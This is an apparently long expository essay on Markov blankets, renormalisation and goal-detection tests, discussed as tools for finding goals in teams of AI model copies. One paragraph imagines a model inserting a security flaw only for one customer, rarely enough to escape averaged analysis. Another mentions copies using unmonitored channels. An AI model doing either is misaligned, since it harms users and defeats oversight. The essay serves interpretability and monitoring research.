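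The score can also mislead if the analyst draws the system's border in the wrong place. Rosas and colleagues point out that any persistent signal from outside the system can score above zero, because the parts do not predict it. For this reason, they used the macaque's wrist position as estimated from the electrodes instead of its actual position. For a team of models, the persistent signal could come from a customer who keeps asking for the same thing. If the analyst leaves the customer out of the system, the customer's goal can look like an emergent property of the team. Rosas and colleagues leave extending their theory to agents and their environments for future work.

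## Drawing the border: Markov blankets

None of the measures so far gives a reliable way to find a system's border. Markov blankets are a tool for finding it. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 to simplify calculations with many uncertain variables. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later built it into a much more ambitious theory, the free energy principle. On this theory, anything that persists has a blanket, and one can treat its inside as holding beliefs about its outside.

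### Three beads on springs

If μ stands for the variables inside, η for those outside and b for the blanket, the definition is

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

This is the same as I(μ; η | b) = 0, so someone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside.

Suppose three beads sit in a row between two walls. Identical springs join each bead to its neighbours and the outer beads to the walls, and heat jostles all three. In suitable units, the beads' displacements from rest follow a normal distribution with this precision matrix:

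| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Right | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The precision matrix is the inverse of the covariance matrix. For normally distributed variables, a zero entry means that the two corresponding variables are independent once all the others are known. The zeros here are there because no spring joins the outer beads directly.

Inverting the matrix gives each outer bead a variance of 0.75 and the middle bead a variance of 1. The covariance is 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between the outer beads, so the outer beads have a correlation of 0.25/0.75 = ⅓. Given the middle bead's position, however, the covariance between the outer two is 0.25 − (0.5 × 0.5)/1 = 0, which makes the middle bead a Markov blanket between them.

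The blanket depends on what the analyst records. If measurements of the middle bead have random error with variance 1, the outer beads still have a correlation of 0.2 after the analyst controls for those measurements.

In a network where arrows run from causes to effects, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm that responds to movement. A burglar or a cat can cause the movement, and a power surge can set off the alarm without any movement. The blanket of "movement" therefore contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is independent of movement when the alarm's state is unknown, but if the alarm has rung, learning that there was a surge makes movement less likely. Statisticians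 call a common effect like the alarm a collider. Once someone knows its state, its causes carry information about each other even if they were independent before.

### From borders to beliefs

Friston divides the blanket into two kinds of state. Sensory states carry influence from the outside to the inside, and active states carry it from the inside to the outside. For one copy of a language model working in a team of copies, the text it reads would be sensory and the commands it issues would be active. Its own computation would be internal, and the shared folder and the other copies would be external.

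Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, write this as four equations for how the external (η), sensory (s), active (a) and internal (μ) states change over time:

change in η = f₁(η, s, a) + noise

change in s = f₂(η, s, a) + noise

change in a = f₃(s, a, μ) + noise

change in μ = f₄(s, a, μ) + noise

The equations for external and sensory states do not include the internal states, and the equations for active and internal states do not include the external states.

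The free energy principle adds an interpretation. Each internal state μ stands for a belief q(η | μ), which is a probability for every possible external state. The variational free energy is

F = −ln p(s, a, μ) + D[q(η | μ) ‖ p(η | s, a, μ)].

The first term is large when the system is in a state unusual for it. The second is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and it is zero if the belief assigns exactly the right probabilities to states outside the system. Friston argues that a system with a blanket will look as if it is keeping F low, and so as if it is inferring what lies beyond its border.

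Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call a system "cognitive" if its most likely internal state, given the blanket, encodes the correct probabilities for the outside. Their definition concerns whole histories, but the equivalent for a single moment is easy to check for the beads. If the middle bead is at position 1, the left bead is most likely to be at 0.5, and the right bead's position has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. The left bead's most likely position matches the right bead's mean position wherever the middle bead is, so it encodes a correct belief about the right bead, and vice versa, although the beads are only being jostled by heat.

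*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes systems that have a model they use from systems that are only models of their surroundings in the eyes of an observer. Its example of the second kind is the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The beads are models in the same weak sense. Seth and colleagues think the claim that a system has a model is justified if it leads to new, testable predictions, which is a much harder condition to meet.

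### A tool or a real border

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that researchers have confused two uses of the blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a statistical model, and it shows which variables matter for estimating another. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real border in the world, such as the edge of an organism or a mind. They say the success of Pearl blankets in statistics doesn't support claims about Friston blankets. Dewhurst, one of the co-authors, made a similar complaint about causal emergence.

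Bruineberg and colleagues mainly criticize a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles drift through a fluid under short-range forces, and a third of them cannot influence the others electrochemically. At the end of the run, Friston drew a link wherever one particle affected another electrochemically, took the eight most densely linked particles as the inside, and traced their blanket. On a plot, the blanket surrounds the eight particles like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that Friston's choices shaped this result. He counted electrochemical links but ignored the other forces in the simulation, and a different threshold for drawing a link would have produced a different network. The closeness of the linked particles was also to be expected, since the forces were short-range.

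A blanket can also put the border in a strange place. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the hammer triggers the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. The patient's brain can trigger the same neurons with a motor command. Because the hammer and the command share an effect, the hammer belongs to the command's blanket, and Friston's scheme would count it among the patient's sensory states. This model leaves out the tendon and the nerve between the hammer and the neurons. Adding them moves the border, and so could adding further steps, down to the chemicals at the last synapse. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the position of a blanket depends partly on how someone chose to model the system.

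Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same mathematical object in different settings, one static and the other changing over time. He compares them to the number 1, which is the same number among the whole numbers and the real numbers but has different properties in each. He also denies that the theory is metaphysics. On his reading, scientists use blankets to build models of borders, which they can test against data and improve. In their response to the published commentaries, Bruineberg and colleagues give "a resounding no" to the claim that the two kinds of blanket are the same.

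Ramstead's second point is the stronger one, because a useful model of a border needs no further justification. But accepting it means giving up something that made blankets attractive to philosophers. In 2019, Ramstead and colleagues had called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological", and others have used blankets to argue about where the mind ends. If a blanket is part of a model, two people who model a patient differently can draw different borders, and they can't settle who is right from the mathematics of blankets alone.

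Seth and colleagues take a middle position. They suggest that a researcher can start with a blanket as a statistical tool and gradually add the mechanisms that maintain the border, such as those by which a cell produces its membrane. The claim that the border is real becomes stronger as the model improves. This seems right, but most of the additional support comes from the biology.

### The step from blanket to inference

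Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) checked the mathematics of Friston's 2013 argument in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* and found that the literature defines a blanket in two ways. One definition requires that the inside and outside do not directly influence each other. The other requires that they be statistically independent given the blanket in the system's long-run distribution. Biehl and colleagues found systems that meet only the first definition and others that meet only the second.

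A later version of the theory closes this gap by ruling out certain circular flows between the groups of states. But Biehl and colleagues show that if the internal and external states also don't influence each other directly, the four groups form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal. The sensory states then cannot act directly on the internal states, and the active states cannot act directly on the external ones, so it is doubtful that the names "sensory" and "active" fit.

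Inferring beliefs from a blanket raises further problems. Friston claims that one can always rewrite the system's motion as a reduction of free energy, with beliefs that depend only on internal states. Biehl and colleagues give a counterexample that meets both definitions. If the beliefs may also depend on the blanket, the claim is trivially true, because one can define the belief as the correct answer. Friston also infers that the belief is correct because small changes would not alter its distance from the truth. This doesn't follow, because the distance can be unaffected by small changes without being zero.

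Biehl and colleagues leave open whether these problems can be fixed, and their criticism does not apply to models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy. Later versions of the theory have more explicit conditions. According to *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026), a 2023 version requires a stable long-run distribution, a blanket in that distribution, and a smooth map between the average inside and the average outside for each state of the blanket. The beads meet all three conditions. These changes may fix the mathematics, but they don't restrict the theory to things we would normally call agents.

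### Sparse links and missing blankets

When a system touches its surroundings only at its border, the border is often a blanket at thermal equilibrium, where the probability of a state depends only on its energy. For example, the energy of the beads is the sum of one term for the left and middle beads and another for the middle and right beads. Once the middle bead's position is fixed, the positions of the outer beads are therefore independent of each other.

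Living things are not at equilibrium, and there the argument can fail. Suppose the middle variable drives the outer two but they do not push back:

change in left = −left + middle + noise

change in middle = −middle + noise

change in right = −right + middle + noise

With equal amounts of independent noise, the outer variables again have a correlation of ⅓. But knowing the middle variable's present value only reduces this to 0.2, because both outer variables also depend on its earlier values. They are independent only given its whole history.

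*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of failure in two well-known models. One is a pair of linked Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations that behaves chaotically. Friston and colleagues had reported a blanket in this model, but only after approximating its distribution with a normal one. When Aguilera and colleagues estimated the distribution from ten million simulated runs, the inside and outside still shared information given the blanket.

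Another model has six switches that influence each other at random. When the influences are symmetric, the system settles into equilibrium and has an exact Markov blanket. When they are asymmetric, it generally has no blanket, and the information shared across the border tends to grow as the system moves further from equilibrium.

Both models have only six variables, and defenders of the free energy principle reply that large systems are different. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, reports a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding a blanket between two parts of a system approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. The blankets in this proof are "soft", meaning some information may leak through. Sakthivadivel measures the leak with an index that is zero for a perfect blanket and tends to zero as systems get larger.

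If the result applies to organisms, it answers the objection that blankets are too rare to be useful. But it also makes them much less informative, because if almost any two parts of a large system have something close to a blanket between them, finding one does little to identify which parts form a unit.

Pearson's simulation is a more direct test, and it illustrates both problems. In it, spots in a chemical reaction grow, divide, compete for a nutrient and die. Pearson measured the average concentration of one chemical inside each spot and in a ring just outside it, in about 96,000 observations. The two concentrations share 0.11 bits of mutual information. If the boundary were a Markov blanket, the mutual information would fall to zero after conditioning on the boundary's state.

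Knowing the chemical concentrations at the boundary lowered it only to 0.09 bits, while knowing the flow of chemicals across the boundary raised it to 0.19 bits. According to Pearson, it rose because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, which makes the flow a collider like the burglar alarm.

A thick enough border did work. Given the flow and the concentrations in a surrounding band about as wide as a spot's radius, the inside shared less than 0.01 bits of information with everything beyond the band. But Pearson then drew disks of the same size in the empty spaces between spots, and a thinner band was enough there. Diffusing chemicals produce such blankets everywhere, whether or not the band surrounds an organism. Neither the success nor the failure of a border distinguished the spots from empty space, though the test is limited because it uses averages for the inside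 and outside and looks at one moment at a time.

Pearson also calculated a free energy for the spots. It rises before a spot divides and falls afterwards, as he had expected from the theory. However, it correlates closely (0.93) with a much simpler measure of how far a spot's profile departs from the average one. The chemical equations contain nothing about beliefs, so a free energy curve that matches the theory's prediction is not evidence of inference.

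### Borders that move

A blanket made of fixed parts cannot describe a flame, because the fuel inside it keeps changing. Organisms also exchange matter with their surroundings, and critics have used such cases against the free energy principle. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) respond with blankets that can move. They define independence over the boundary's history instead of at a single moment, which solves the problem of the middle variable that drives the other two.

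This makes blankets even more plentiful. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that every element has one at every moment, and that some further principle must pick out the blankets that correspond to objects. Their principle is simplicity, so the best division into objects is the one that gives the most compact description of how the whole system behaves.

Their algorithm looks for this division as follows:

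1. The data are repeated measurements of many small elements. For a burning fuse, they are the temperature, fuel and oxygen supply at each point. The analyst also decides how many objects to allow for.
2. The algorithm assumes that a few hidden macro variables summarise the interior, the boundary and the environment. Each set changes by a linear rule plus noise. The interior and the environment can affect the boundary, and it can affect them, but they cannot affect each other directly.
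3. At every time step, each element has a label: internal, boundary or external. The label determines which macro variables explain its measurements.
4. An element cannot change directly from external to internal, or back. It has to spend time as part of the boundary first.
5. The fit alternates between two tasks. Given the current estimate of the macro variables, the algorithm works out how likely each label is for each element. Given those labels, it re-estimates the macro variables, and then it updates the rules that govern both.
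6. Beck and Ramstead run the whole procedure at least ten times, with 50 passes through the data each time. They keep the run with the highest score, which rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

As a flame travels along a fuse, a point ahead of it starts as external, becomes boundary when the front arrives, then internal while it burns, then boundary again, and finally external. Burnt and unburnt fuse are both external but look very different, so the algorithm allows several patterns of measurements under one label.

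Beck and Ramstead tried the method on four simulations. In one, a burning fuse, the preferred solution labelled the burning zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. The internal variable followed the heat released, but the environment variable best tracked the flame's position. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object.

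The next test was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum along the row. An older method with fixed blankets always picks an object centred on the middle ball, however the balls move. The new method most often labels the moving balls as the object, whichever side they are on, and the still balls as the environment. Its second most common labelling makes the still balls the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other.

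In the third test, the data came from a single point that moves chaotically between two regions. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in one region and "environment" in the other. These labels describe phases of one thing's behaviour, so they do not mark a border between things.

The last test is the closest to biology. Simulated particles start in disorder and form a cell-like cluster with a nucleus and a membrane. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and used five: the disordered particles, a simple and a complex form of the membrane, and a loose and a tight form of the nucleus. It found recognisable parts, but it treated a part as a new object when that part's behaviour changed.

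These results show that a program can follow a moving border without being told where to look. They are weaker evidence that it finds the right border, because Beck and Ramstead judge the answers largely by whether they match human intuition. Beck and Ramstead also say the linear version cannot be relied on for prediction, since it treats all non-linear behaviour as noise.

The algorithm does not guarantee a strict blanket either. Beck and Ramstead argue that the inside and outside are independent given the boundary's history, because neither acts directly on the other. This holds if each boundary variable responds to only one side, as in the equations with separate sensory and active states, but the algorithm also allows boundary variables that respond to both. Suppose such a variable changes at a rate equal to the inside plus the outside. The boundary is again a collider, and its history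 gives the sum of the two, so anyone who also knows the inside can work out the outside.

### From a border to an agent

Researchers disagree about whether a blanket is enough to identify an agent. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) says that the blanket condition identifies one part of a larger system as an agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, explicitly denies that every system with a blanket is alive, autonomous or an agent. On that theory, a blanket is only a way to redescribe a system that already maintains itself, measures its surroundings and controls them.

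Ordinary objects are a good reason to side with the second view. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the idea to product design and identifies a cup's blanket with its surface, including the wall, rim and handle. A cup has no goals, however well its surface separates inside from outside.

There are also far too many blankets for each to mark an agent. Suppose ten copies of a model affect each other only through what they read and write. For any group of copies, the full record of what its members read and write is a blanket between that group and everything else. Ten copies form 1,023 possible groups, including single copies and the whole team, so there are 1,023 candidates even without looking inside a copy. Blankets can also sit inside other blankets, so a blanket at one level does not rule out another above or below it. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa use this nesting to describe a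 system that has beliefs about its own beliefs.

The candidates also depend on what the analyst treats as a variable. The copies' shared weights don't affect these blankets if the analyst treats them as fixed. But if the analysis covers many teams with different weights, one copy's behaviour can reveal something about the weights, and therefore about the other copies. The weights then have to be part of the blanket.

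A Markov blanket doesn't show which side the agent is on. Beck and Ramstead's equations treat the inside and the outside alike, so the same record that shows how a system responds to its environment also shows how the environment responds to the system. They also count two systems as the same type of object if their boundaries behave in the same way, whatever happens inside. Treating a chatbot's transcript as the blanket therefore identifies which system has the goal no better than closure did.

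An analyst can use a Markov blanket to check a border that someone has already proposed. If two copies still carry information about each other after the analyst has accounted for every message and file they exchanged, something is missing from the record. It could be an unmonitored channel or a common influence, such as the same failed test. The analyst needs to find out which before judging whether one copy is acting alone.

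To identify an agent using Markov blankets, the analyst needs a reason to prefer one blanket over the others, such as simplicity or the highest Φ, the measure from integrated information theory. The analyst also needs evidence of a goal. The surface of an iron filing and Romeo's skin can both serve as blankets, so telling the two apart still requires William James's test of whether the system finds a way around a wall that blocks its path.

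## Renormalisation: which details stop mattering

Markov blankets concern where a system ends, whereas renormalisation, a method from physics, returns to the question of how coarsely to describe it. Most of the earlier tools are used to assess one coarse-graining at a time. Renormalisation involves repeating the same coarse-graining many times and tracking how the description changes. Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed it in the 1960s and 1970s to explain why very different materials behave alike near a phase transition, such as the point at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism.

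In each round of renormalisation, the physicist first coarse-grains the system by summing or averaging over its finest variables. The physicist then rescales it, changing the units so that the new description has the same form as the old one and the same steps can be repeated. A few numbers, called couplings, describe how strongly the variables influence each other, and their path from round to round is called the flow. A fixed point is a description that another round leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, a feature is relevant if it grows with each round, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays the same.

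### A chain of spins

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising model, a row of tiny magnets called spins. Each spin s points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbours tend to agree. The probability of a whole arrangement is proportional to

exp(K × Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁),

where the coupling K sets the strength of this tendency. At K = 1, two neighbours agree 88% of the time.

To coarse-grain the chain, sum over both values of every second spin. If such a spin sits between neighbours a and b, its two values together contribute

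exp(K(a + b)) + exp(−K(a + b)) = 2 cosh(K(a + b)).

This equals 2 cosh 2K if a and b agree, and 2 if they don't. A direct coupling K′ between a and b would give agreement exp(2K′) times the weight of disagreement. The two descriptions therefore match if exp(2K′) = cosh 2K, which means that

K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

The remaining spins form another Ising chain with half as many spins, and their probabilities are exactly what they were in the original chain. Rescaling treats the gap between neighbouring spins, now two old spacings, as one new spacing. A coupling of 1 becomes 0.66, then 0.35, and continues towards zero. A stronger coupling also goes to zero but takes more rounds, because each round reduces a large coupling K by only about 0.35.

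A weak magnetic field h that favours "up" adds h × Σ sᵢ to the exponent. The rule for K stays the same as long as h is small, and the field becomes h′ = h(1 + tanh 2K).

| Round | Coupling K | Neighbours agree | Field h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 88% | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 67% | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 51% | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 50% | 0.074 |

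After five rounds, the coupling has almost disappeared but the field remains, so the chain consists of nearly independent spins that lean slightly towards "up". The field nearly doubles in the first round and barely changes in the last.

An irrelevant feature can still have a lasting effect. If the coupling had been zero from the start, the field would have stayed at 0.010, but the coupling made it about seven times stronger before disappearing.

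The central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a normal distribution, is another case. Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, treat it as repeated renormalisation. Each round adds two independent draws from a distribution and divides by √2, and the result's distribution is used in the next round. This leaves the variance unchanged, multiplies the third cumulant, which measures lopsidedness, by 0.71, and halves the fourth, which describes how heavy the tails are. After ten rounds, 3% of the third cumulant and 0.1% of the fourth remain. The normal distribution is the fixed point. Apart from the variance and any nonzero mean, which grows by a factor of √2 per round, the details of the original distribution are irrelevant.

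### What plays each part in a neural network

The chain is easy to renormalise because it has a notion of distance, mostly local interactions, and a natural direction for coarse-graining, from short distances to long ones. A neural network has no obvious equivalent of any of these.

| Ingredient | In the chain | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Position in the row | Position in the text, or similarity between patterns of activity |
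| Local interactions | Each spin affects two neighbours | A neuron can usually affect every neuron in the next layer |
| Direction | From short distances to long | Depth, length of text, or share of the variation explained |

Even in physics, summing out spins can destroy locality. On a square grid, each spin has four neighbours, and summing it out couples all four to each other. Repeating this adds more and more interactions between distant spins. Dropping those interactions restores locality but makes the probabilities approximate.

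Depth is a popular candidate for the direction. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026) recounts how several researchers have compared a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to a renormalisation flow, because each layer combines information from several words and the representations go from mostly grammatical to mostly about meaning. But the comparison is loose, since a typical transformer has as many numbers per word in its last layer as in its first, so it doesn't have to discard detail. Each layer also has its own weights, so the network doesn't apply the same rule repeatedly.

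Some theorems also connect the two subjects. Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, prove that for one family of data distributions, the features a trained network extracts reach the same fixed point that renormalising the data would. Their proof assumes that certain correlations in the network's output stay constant throughout training, as renormalisation would require, and that the probability of each data point depends only on its distance from the origin, which is not true of text or images. In their earlier result, the data were Ising chains and the network's coupling went to zero, as in the table.

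### Scale-aware interpretability

The most developed proposal for using renormalisation on AI systems is *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda whose co-authors include Fernando Rosas, who also worked on closure and synergy. Greenspan and colleagues expect renormalisation to be a rich analogy for neural networks, one that suggests questions to ask about a network and ways an analysis might fail. They don't claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the physicists' strict sense.

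They distinguish the coarse-graining that a network itself carries out as it learns and runs, called implicit renormalisation, from the coarse-graining that an analyst applies to the network. Their clearest example of the implicit kind is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The noise level serves as the scale. At high noise only the overall composition is visible, and edges and textures appear as the noise falls. In language models, candidates for the scale include the length of text over which a feature persists and the size of the patterns in the network's activity.

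An analyst applies explicit renormalisation after the fact. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features, work a little like this. A small one may find a single feature for "scientist", while a larger one finds separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The analyst can therefore change the level of detail by changing the autoencoder's size, but the resulting levels may not match any that the network uses.

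The analyst would supply a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and an observable, which is a measurable behaviour that the coarse description has to reproduce within a stated error. The method would return a shorter list of features, ranked by their effect on the observable, and a limit on how much any disturbance confined to the discarded features could change that observable. Greenspan and colleagues call the existence of such a limit separation of scales. If the limit held, it would be valuable to anyone worried that dangerous behaviour might arise from small details.

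Which details are relevant always depends on the choice of observable. They add that coarse-graining a network without a stopping point would end in meaningless noise. With no field, for example, the spin chain flows to a state in which every spin is an independent coin toss.

So far this is a plan. Greenspan and colleagues propose building a toy model and then a general tool, and they expect to prove separation of scales in restricted settings first. They acknowledge that finding the right scale is largely trial and error, and that rescaling a network would need principles nobody yet knows. In physics, units of measurement guide the rescaling, but the numbers in a network have no units.

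### Blocks of neurons

An experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues shows how much depends on these choices. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (October 2026), they applied a block rule to a small network during grokking, when a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly begins to solve new ones. The network had 500 neurons between input and output and learned addition modulo 97, which works like adding hours on a 97-hour clock. It trained on half of the 9,409 possible sums. Across 30 runs, accuracy on the other half rose most steeply around epoch 145 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and every run reached 99% by epoch 182.

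The procedure was as follows:

1. For each pair of neurons, compute a coupling, which measures how far the effect on the network's error of scaling one neuron depends on the scale of the other. It is large if the two neurons respond to the same inputs and push the output in similar directions.
2. Neurons have no positions, so arrange them in a row that puts strongly coupled ones close together.
3. Merge neighbours into pairs, which turns 500 neurons into 250 blocks. The coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their members.
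4. Summarise each row with two numbers, the average strength of coupling between nearest neighbours and between next-nearest neighbours.
5. Repeat this at 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay (a pressure during training that keeps weights small), and fit a linear rule that predicts the two numbers after merging from the two numbers before.

Under the fitted rule, differences grow by a factor of 1.57 in one direction and 1.62 in the other, so Chen and colleagues call both directions relevant. From these factors they calculated five critical exponents, which describe how quickly quantities such as the variation between runs change near the transition. Separate measurements of the exponents agreed with the calculated values to within 1.2–9.7%. The difference was 3.1% in the most independent check, which compared the sharpness of the transition for seven moduli.

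The numerical agreement is interesting, but the block rule gives it less support than it appears to have. Locality is weak, because the closest pairs of neurons are coupled only 2.1 times as strongly as the most distant pairs. Some of that difference is built in, since the row was arranged to put strong couplings close together. Chen and colleagues compared this arrangement with a random ordering of the same neurons, but a harder test would scramble the couplings and then order the neurons by the same method.

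The fit also effectively uses far fewer than 65 points, because Chen and colleagues weight the points by their closeness to the transition. By their formula, five points carry 97% of the total weight, and each of the two fitted equations has three unknowns. They merged the neurons only once, so they did not observe whether the same growth would continue in a second round.

The label "relevant" also depends on how the variables are rescaled, and the method lacks a principle for choosing this. Chen and colleagues describe each block by the average size of its two neurons. If they had used the total size, every block coupling would be a quarter as large. The growth factors would then be about 0.39 and 0.40, so both directions would count as irrelevant. Physicists settle such choices by requiring a fixed point, but Chen and colleagues fitted their rule around the moment of grokking without showing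 that this moment is a fixed point.

The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that grokking on this task follows regular scaling patterns that a few numbers can summarise. Those numbers track training time and weight decay, and they describe how the network learns. The blocks need not correspond to anything the network computes.

### Coarse-graining a mouse's brain

Neuroscientists also lack a useful measure of distance, because neurons can connect to others far across a recording site. In *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018) used correlation instead. They recorded 1,485 cells in the hippocampus of a mouse running along a virtual track. They paired the two most correlated cells, then the two most correlated of those remaining, until every cell had a partner. They added the activity within each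 pair, rescaled the sum so that its average nonzero value was 1, and repeated the process on the resulting clusters until each contained 256 cells.

As clusters grew, the distribution of their activity settled into a shape different from the normal distribution that independent cells would approach. The probability that a whole cluster was silent also fell more slowly with cluster size than it would for independent cells. Meshulam and colleagues found the same patterns in three mice and concluded that a non-trivial fixed point describes the network. They took this as a possible sign of criticality, meaning that the brain operates close to a phase transition.

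Later work supports a simpler explanation, in which the scaling comes from variety among independent cells. Many cells in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire when the animal is in particular places. Meshulam and colleagues had simulated independent place cells, but these did not reproduce the scaling. Briguglio, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Place-cell heterogeneity underlies power-laws in hippocampal activity*, used a 40-metre virtual track, long enough to show that some cells fire in many places and others in few. When they included this variety in their simulations, independent cells reproduced the scaling with matching exponents. If all cells had firing zones of the same size, there would be a visible kink at the cluster size where merging stops adding overlapping zones. Variety smooths out the kink, so the result looks the same at every scale.

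Briguglio and colleagues also found that the exponents change with the number of cells and the length of track analysed, which should not happen in a system that is truly the same at every scale.

The method does work in some settings. *The phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality* (Nascimento, Castro and Cambrainha, 2025) tested it on two simulated networks whose critical points are known exactly, and found scaling only close to those points. This required a suitable time step. Steps so short that nearly every entry in the data is "silent", or so long that nearly every entry is "active", produce false signs of criticality. The simulations did not include an animal moving through space, so they do not rule out Briguglio and colleagues' explanation for the hippocampus.

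*Hierarchical organization of critical brain dynamics* (Cambrainha, Castro and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying goals. It compared mice that could earn a reward by licking when an image changed with the same mice seeing the images with no reward available. The visual cortex departed further from the independent case while the mice were doing the task, although the hippocampus hardly changed. This suggests that coarse-grained activity can reflect whether an animal is pursuing something. It doesn't show what the animal is pursuing, and a difference in alertness might have the same effect. The primary visual cortex appears closest to criticality by the measures based on activity at single moments, but areas higher in the hierarchy appear closest by the measure based on timing.

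### Would a goal survive?

In renormalisation, a feature is "relevant" if it persists or grows under coarse-graining, whether or not anything pursues it. The magnetic field in the chain is relevant in the early rounds, for example, although the spins do not have the goal of pointing up. Still, if goals tend to be among the features that survive, the method could at least narrow the search for them.

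There is good reason to expect this, because a goal typically stays the same while the means of reaching it change, so it should remain useful for prediction after the details have been removed. Greenspan and colleagues note that language models track slowly changing features of a text, such as the setting, the speaker and the emotional tone, as well as fast-changing ones such as grammar. A goal that shapes a whole conversation would be one of the slowly changing features.

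The central limit example shows roughly how large the effect can be. Suppose each small action by one copy in a team pushes the work towards some result by 0.1 units on average, with random variation of 1 unit. Nobody would notice the push in a single action. But if the actions vary independently, each round of renormalisation multiplies the push by √2 and leaves the variation at 1. After ten rounds, each block covers 1,024 actions, and the push is 3.2 units.

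But any steady bias, such as a habit, a flaw in the training data or a river's current, would grow in the same way, so survival is weak evidence that something is a goal.

Coarse-graining would also remove some goals. A model might insert a security flaw into a program only when it is working for one particular customer. If this happens once in 10,000 tasks, it nearly vanishes from any average over tasks, although it may be what matters most about the model. Greenspan and colleagues say their approach could fail in a related way, when a feature shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour. They borrow the physicists' term "dangerously irrelevant" for such features. A proof of separation of scales would rule out these cases, but only for the observable that the analyst had thought to protect.

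Successful control can also hide a goal. A thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees while the outdoor temperature and the heater's output vary widely. Several of the candidate schemes rank variables by how much they vary, so they would keep the outdoor temperature and the heater's output and discard the room temperature, which is the one variable the thermostat controls.

Renormalisation gives little help with borders either. Meshulam and colleagues' pairing rule pairs every cell with another, even if the two are unrelated. It would group ten unrelated copies of a model into five pairs.

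In the mouse recordings, the animal's position is a clear example of a variable that survives coarse-graining without being a goal. Fewer than half of the cells that Meshulam and colleagues recorded were place cells, but after a few rounds of coarse-graining, nearly every cluster responded to a particular place. In Briguglio and colleagues' experiment, position was enough to explain the scaling, even though the water rewards appeared at random points along the track and the mouse had no fixed destination.

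## Testing whether a level has goals

Imagine two coins on one axle inside a sealed box, both showing heads. Once a second, a mechanism randomly either gives the axle half a turn or leaves it alone, so either both coins flip or neither does, and they always match. This is a physical version of the two bits that preserve only their parity, which did well on CP, closure and synergy. The walls of the box are a Markov blanket. But if someone opens the box and turns one coin over by hand, the coins stop matching, and nothing in the box makes them match again.

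The coins keep a pattern without seeking it. Detecting that difference takes a test designed for goals.

### Agent or device

Describing a system as having goals has to predict its behavior better than the alternatives do, which is true for a chess computer but not for iron filings. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes this kind of comparison from Dennett and turns it into a probability.

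They describe a device by a rule that maps what it senses to what it does, and an agent by a function that it optimises. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over a list of candidate agents, and D is the same average over candidate devices. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal of keeping the room near a set temperature.

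Orseau and colleagues tested this by moving a marker around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent heads for one balloon and sometimes makes mistakes. Each candidate device's next move depends on its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. The table shows −ln of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 2.3 means a factor of ten in probability.

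| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

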